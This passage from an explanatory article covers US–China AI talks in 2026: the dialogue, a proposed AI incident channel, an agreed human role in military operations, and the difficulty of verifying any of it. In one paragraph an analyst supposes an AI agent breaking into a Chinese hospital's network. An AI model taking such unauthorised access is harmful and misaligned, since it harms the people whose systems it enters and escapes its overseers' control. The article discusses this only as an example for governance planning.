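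If Kestria was likely to identify the attacker and retaliate in kind, a mistaken attack would do Norvane more harm, so Norvane would need better evidence before attacking. Kestria would also have to believe that an inspection made sabotage less likely, which would be hard if the inspectors' map of the cooling system would help the saboteurs.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the regular dialogue as being on artificial intelligence, while the White House calls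 it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

As far as the public announcements show, neither part includes inspections, involves an outside body, or requires either government to let the other test its models or visit its data centres. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

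One government could still use the channel to pass a finding to the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. China could report the break-in through the channel, and the United States could ask the company to stop the agent. But China would have to accept the American account of what had happened, because only the American side could examine the company's records.

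Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would also face the disclosure dilemma, because a detailed warning could reveal a weakness in the victim's network or how its intelligence service had traced the agent. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

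The agenda for the dialogue covers more than the channel. Bessent has said that future talks could address uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That exchange is probably the most useful item for any later verification, because if both countries tested models in similar ways, each could at least understand what the other meant by a dangerous-capability finding. In a Caixin article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

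On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult, because satellite photographs of a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer or a program chose the target, and records of military decisions are among the most secret.

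China and the United States are also still competing over the chips that inspectors would have to count. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls give the United States some knowledge of where its chips go, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which do not pass through American customs. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA.

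United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government was known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
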